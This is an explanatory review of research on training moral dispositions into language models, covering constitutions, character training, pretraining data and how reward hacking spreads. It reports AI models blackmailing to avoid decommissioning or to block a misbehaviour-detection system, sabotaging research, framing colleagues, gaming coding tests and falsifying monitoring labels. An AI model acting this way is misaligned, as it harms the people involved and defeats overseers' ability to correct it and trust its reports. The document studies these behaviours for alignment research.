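*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found that agents in repeated games often failed to act morally even when the description spelled out the moral issue, particularly when acting morally lowered their payoffs.

### Written principles and the reasons for them

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written statement of principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have, and lists several Claude models among its authors.

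*Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution to produce training examples and rank responses. The principles thus affect the reward without anyone having to write them as a formula, which is what Tennant's team did. A few principles are fixed prohibitions, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons, but the constitution relies mostly on explanation. Anthropic thinks that giving reasons makes training more likely to produce good values, and concedes that Claude's outputs may not always live up to them.

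The company's own researchers have tested whether reasons help. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, placed models in fictional scenes that tempted them to misbehave. In one, the model finds out that a company is about to decommission it and that the employee responsible is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. The researchers averaged the results of scenes involving blackmail, sabotaged research and framing someone for a crime. They measured training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

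| Further training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI not giving in to similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people about their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

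Training on examples of good behaviour alone had surprisingly little effect. An AI that passes up a chance to blackmail someone might do so for many reasons, including not noticing the opportunity. Adding reasoning to the examples narrows down the possible explanations.

The advice examples are more striking because the person asking for advice, not the AI, faces the temptation. Training in judgement still changed the AI's behaviour, which the results on moral dilemmas gave little reason to expect. The quality of the judgement mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent.

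Training a model on close copies of a test can raise its score without improving its behavior much elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenes like those in the table, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and invented stories about AI characters who behave well, none of which contained model conversations. Training on a large collection of these texts cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

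Some of the good behaviour seems to be specific to a character called Claude. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think".

### Training a character

If a disposition belongs to a character that the model plays, developers can try to train the character directly. Companies already do this but publish few details. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released a version of this training that anyone can use. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a loving assistant, a sarcastic one and a saboteur that disguises harmful advice as help.

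A separate teacher model answered questions in character, and the researchers trained a smaller model to prefer those answers to its own. The smaller model then described its new character at length and held conversations with itself. Training it on 12,000 of these texts filled in details that the original ten statements had left out.

Models' descriptions of themselves are poor evidence of how they behave, so Maiya and colleagues told each model to choose one of two traits and adopt it without revealing which, then had a judge model infer the choice from its answers. From 25,000 such answers, they ranked about 150 traits by how readily the model adopted them. The average correlation between the rankings of three different models was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after the models were trained to have the same character. The trained characters were also harder to break than characters created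 by instructions alone.

The method also worked for the saboteur, which became more argumentative and less remorseful. This suggests that training can give a model a character fairly reliably, whether that character is moral or not. The training changed the models' manner more than the content of their answers. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the original model and its caring, sarcastic and poetic versions all declined, each in its own style. People could easily mistake a kind manner for a moral disposition, and a test based on traits such as "supportive" does not distinguish the two.

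Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, gave models a disposition by training a small add-on on text that followed a constitution, without showing it any harmful requests. Models with the add-on better resisted attempts to trick them into misbehaving, especially in long conversations. Operators can adjust its strength, but a stronger setting makes the model less willing to help with innocent requests. Operators can presumably also weaken the disposition, so it offers little protection against them.

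### What a model learns from before anyone corrects it

Language models first learn to predict text that includes a good deal about AI, such as stories of murderous computers and articles by safety researchers worried about deceptive systems. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this text makes models behave worse. They trained four small models from scratch on about 500 billion tokens each, varying only the material about AI.

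The models then answered questions about what an AI assistant should do in a difficult situation. Each question offered a good option and a tempting bad one, such as avoiding shutdown. The extra documents in the last two rows below made up about 1 per cent of the text, and the researchers wrote them to match one set of questions but not the other:

| Text about AI | Bad choices, matched questions | Bad choices, other questions |
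|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The last column matters most because it shows the models had not just memorised answers to particular questions. But both sets of questions used the same two-option format, and choosing the better of two described actions is closer to judgement than to behaviour. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too small for more realistic tests.

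Adding examples of good behaviour helped much more than removing bad ones. Many of the good documents described an AI that considered the bad option and rejected it, whereas the model that had seen little about AI had little to guide its behaviour.

The researchers then gave all four models the same further training to act as assistants. With a prompt that encouraged good behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary one. The model trained on extra bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may have corrected its faults more easily. Good examples worked almost as well when the researchers added them only at the very end of the first stage.

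Text of this kind can also affect what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents describing different sets of principles and then gave them identical fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values.

### When later training points the other way

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tests how easily such an effect breaks. In its invented world, an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. One model was trained on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow a charter, which favours qualified crews that have had the least work. Another was trained on documents about clerks who hire the cheapest crew. Both were then trained on 8,192 assignments in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest.

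When the charter and the price later pointed to different crews, the charter model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. The researchers then repeated the practice stage but replaced 164 of the assignments (2 per cent) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. This time, the charter model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46 per cent of the time.

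The 2 per cent figure makes the models look more fragile than they were. The other 98 per cent of the practice assignments gave no information about which motive to follow, so all the informative ones rewarded the wrong motive. Still, real training data will often include many examples that fit several motives and a few that reward the wrong one.

The charter model changed more than the profit model did, but this does not show that selfishness is the default. Hiring cheaply benefits the clerk's employer, not the clerk. The text that models first train on also gives them some inclination towards profit, and most of the comparisons are based on a single training run.

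In conversation, the charter model that had switched to pursuing profit still endorsed the charter about as readily as the one that had not. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model often cited the charter in its written reasoning, sometimes word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew. Asking these models about their values would not have revealed the change in their behaviour.

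Describing a rule to a model was also a weak substitute for having the model practise it. In one experiment, the practice assignments covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. Training on documents about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 per cent in one model and from 26 to 37 per cent in another. The improvement shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents, leaving only descriptions.

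Kutasov and colleagues found, more encouragingly, that the benefits of constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But their training tasks were meant to make the model less harmful, so the later training encouraged the same behaviour as the documents. Their result is therefore compatible with the clerks' behaviour, since a disposition may last as long as later training supports it and give way when even a small part of that training rewards something else.

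Other evidence is mixed. According to Baines and colleagues, researchers at OpenAI found that the effects of such documents tended to disappear with further training in reasoning. Baines and colleagues also acknowledge that the public methods they copied may be worse than those AI companies have.

### When cheating on one task spreads

Later training can unintentionally work against a moral disposition. Developers reward a coding model for passing tests, and sometimes the model finds a way to pass without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) confirmed an earlier finding that a model that learns to do this may begin to misbehave in other ways.

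Researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that honest solutions would fail. The instructions hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. In most runs the model learned to cheat, and by the end it did so almost every time. It also behaved worse in scenarios unrelated to coding. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system for detecting misbehaviour, and in another it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. In runs where the model never learned to cheat, its behaviour in these scenarios did not get worse.

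Cheating may spread more readily in language models than in bacteria because human writing links one kind of wrongdoing with another, so a model that learns to cheat on tests also becomes more like a character who would frame a colleague. A remedy called inoculation prompting fits this explanation. During training, the researchers told the model that passing the tests was its only goal and that reward hacking was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated, but in the other scenes it behaved about as well as models that had never cheated. Closing the loopholes so that the model couldn't cheat also prevented the wider misbehavior.

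Jose and Stastny hoped to provide the same protection in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. Afterwards it spoke well of reward hacking and defended this view in debate. But once it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models not trained on the documents. Its overall misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

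Training on documents did work when it created a new association. If the documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical opinions, models that learned to reward hack went on to express those opinions. The existing link between reward hacking and other wrongdoing was harder to remove.

No other method offers complete protection either. Tice and colleagues found that documents about well-behaved AI did not stop the effects of narrow bad training from spreading, and Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking. Jose and Stastny mention another team that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that researchers have found several ways to correct an affected model quickly, but developers can use them only if they notice the problem.

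### What developers report about their own systems

Anthropic reports that in its own 2026 tests, Claude Sonnet 5 kept to the company's constitution better than Sonnet 4.6 and was less prone to risky actions on its own initiative. However, it was slightly more likely to go along with harmful instructions from the operator of a service, and it fell short of the company's more capable recent models.

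Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in their blackmail, sabotage and framing scenes, though they warn that this does not guarantee its safety elsewhere. The older models in their experiments finished their initial training before the original blackmail study came out, but later models may have trained on accounts of it, which makes a perfect score harder to interpret.

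Models still showed serious faults in other tests. Anthropic's alignment research blog lists case studies from 2026 in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, helped with fraud and falsified labels used for monitoring AI.

A model can behave better than its predecessors and still be more dangerous. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company considered the model the best aligned it had yet released, but also probably the one that posed the greatest risk from misalignment. A more capable system can do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does three times as much damage each time, the expected harm rises by half.
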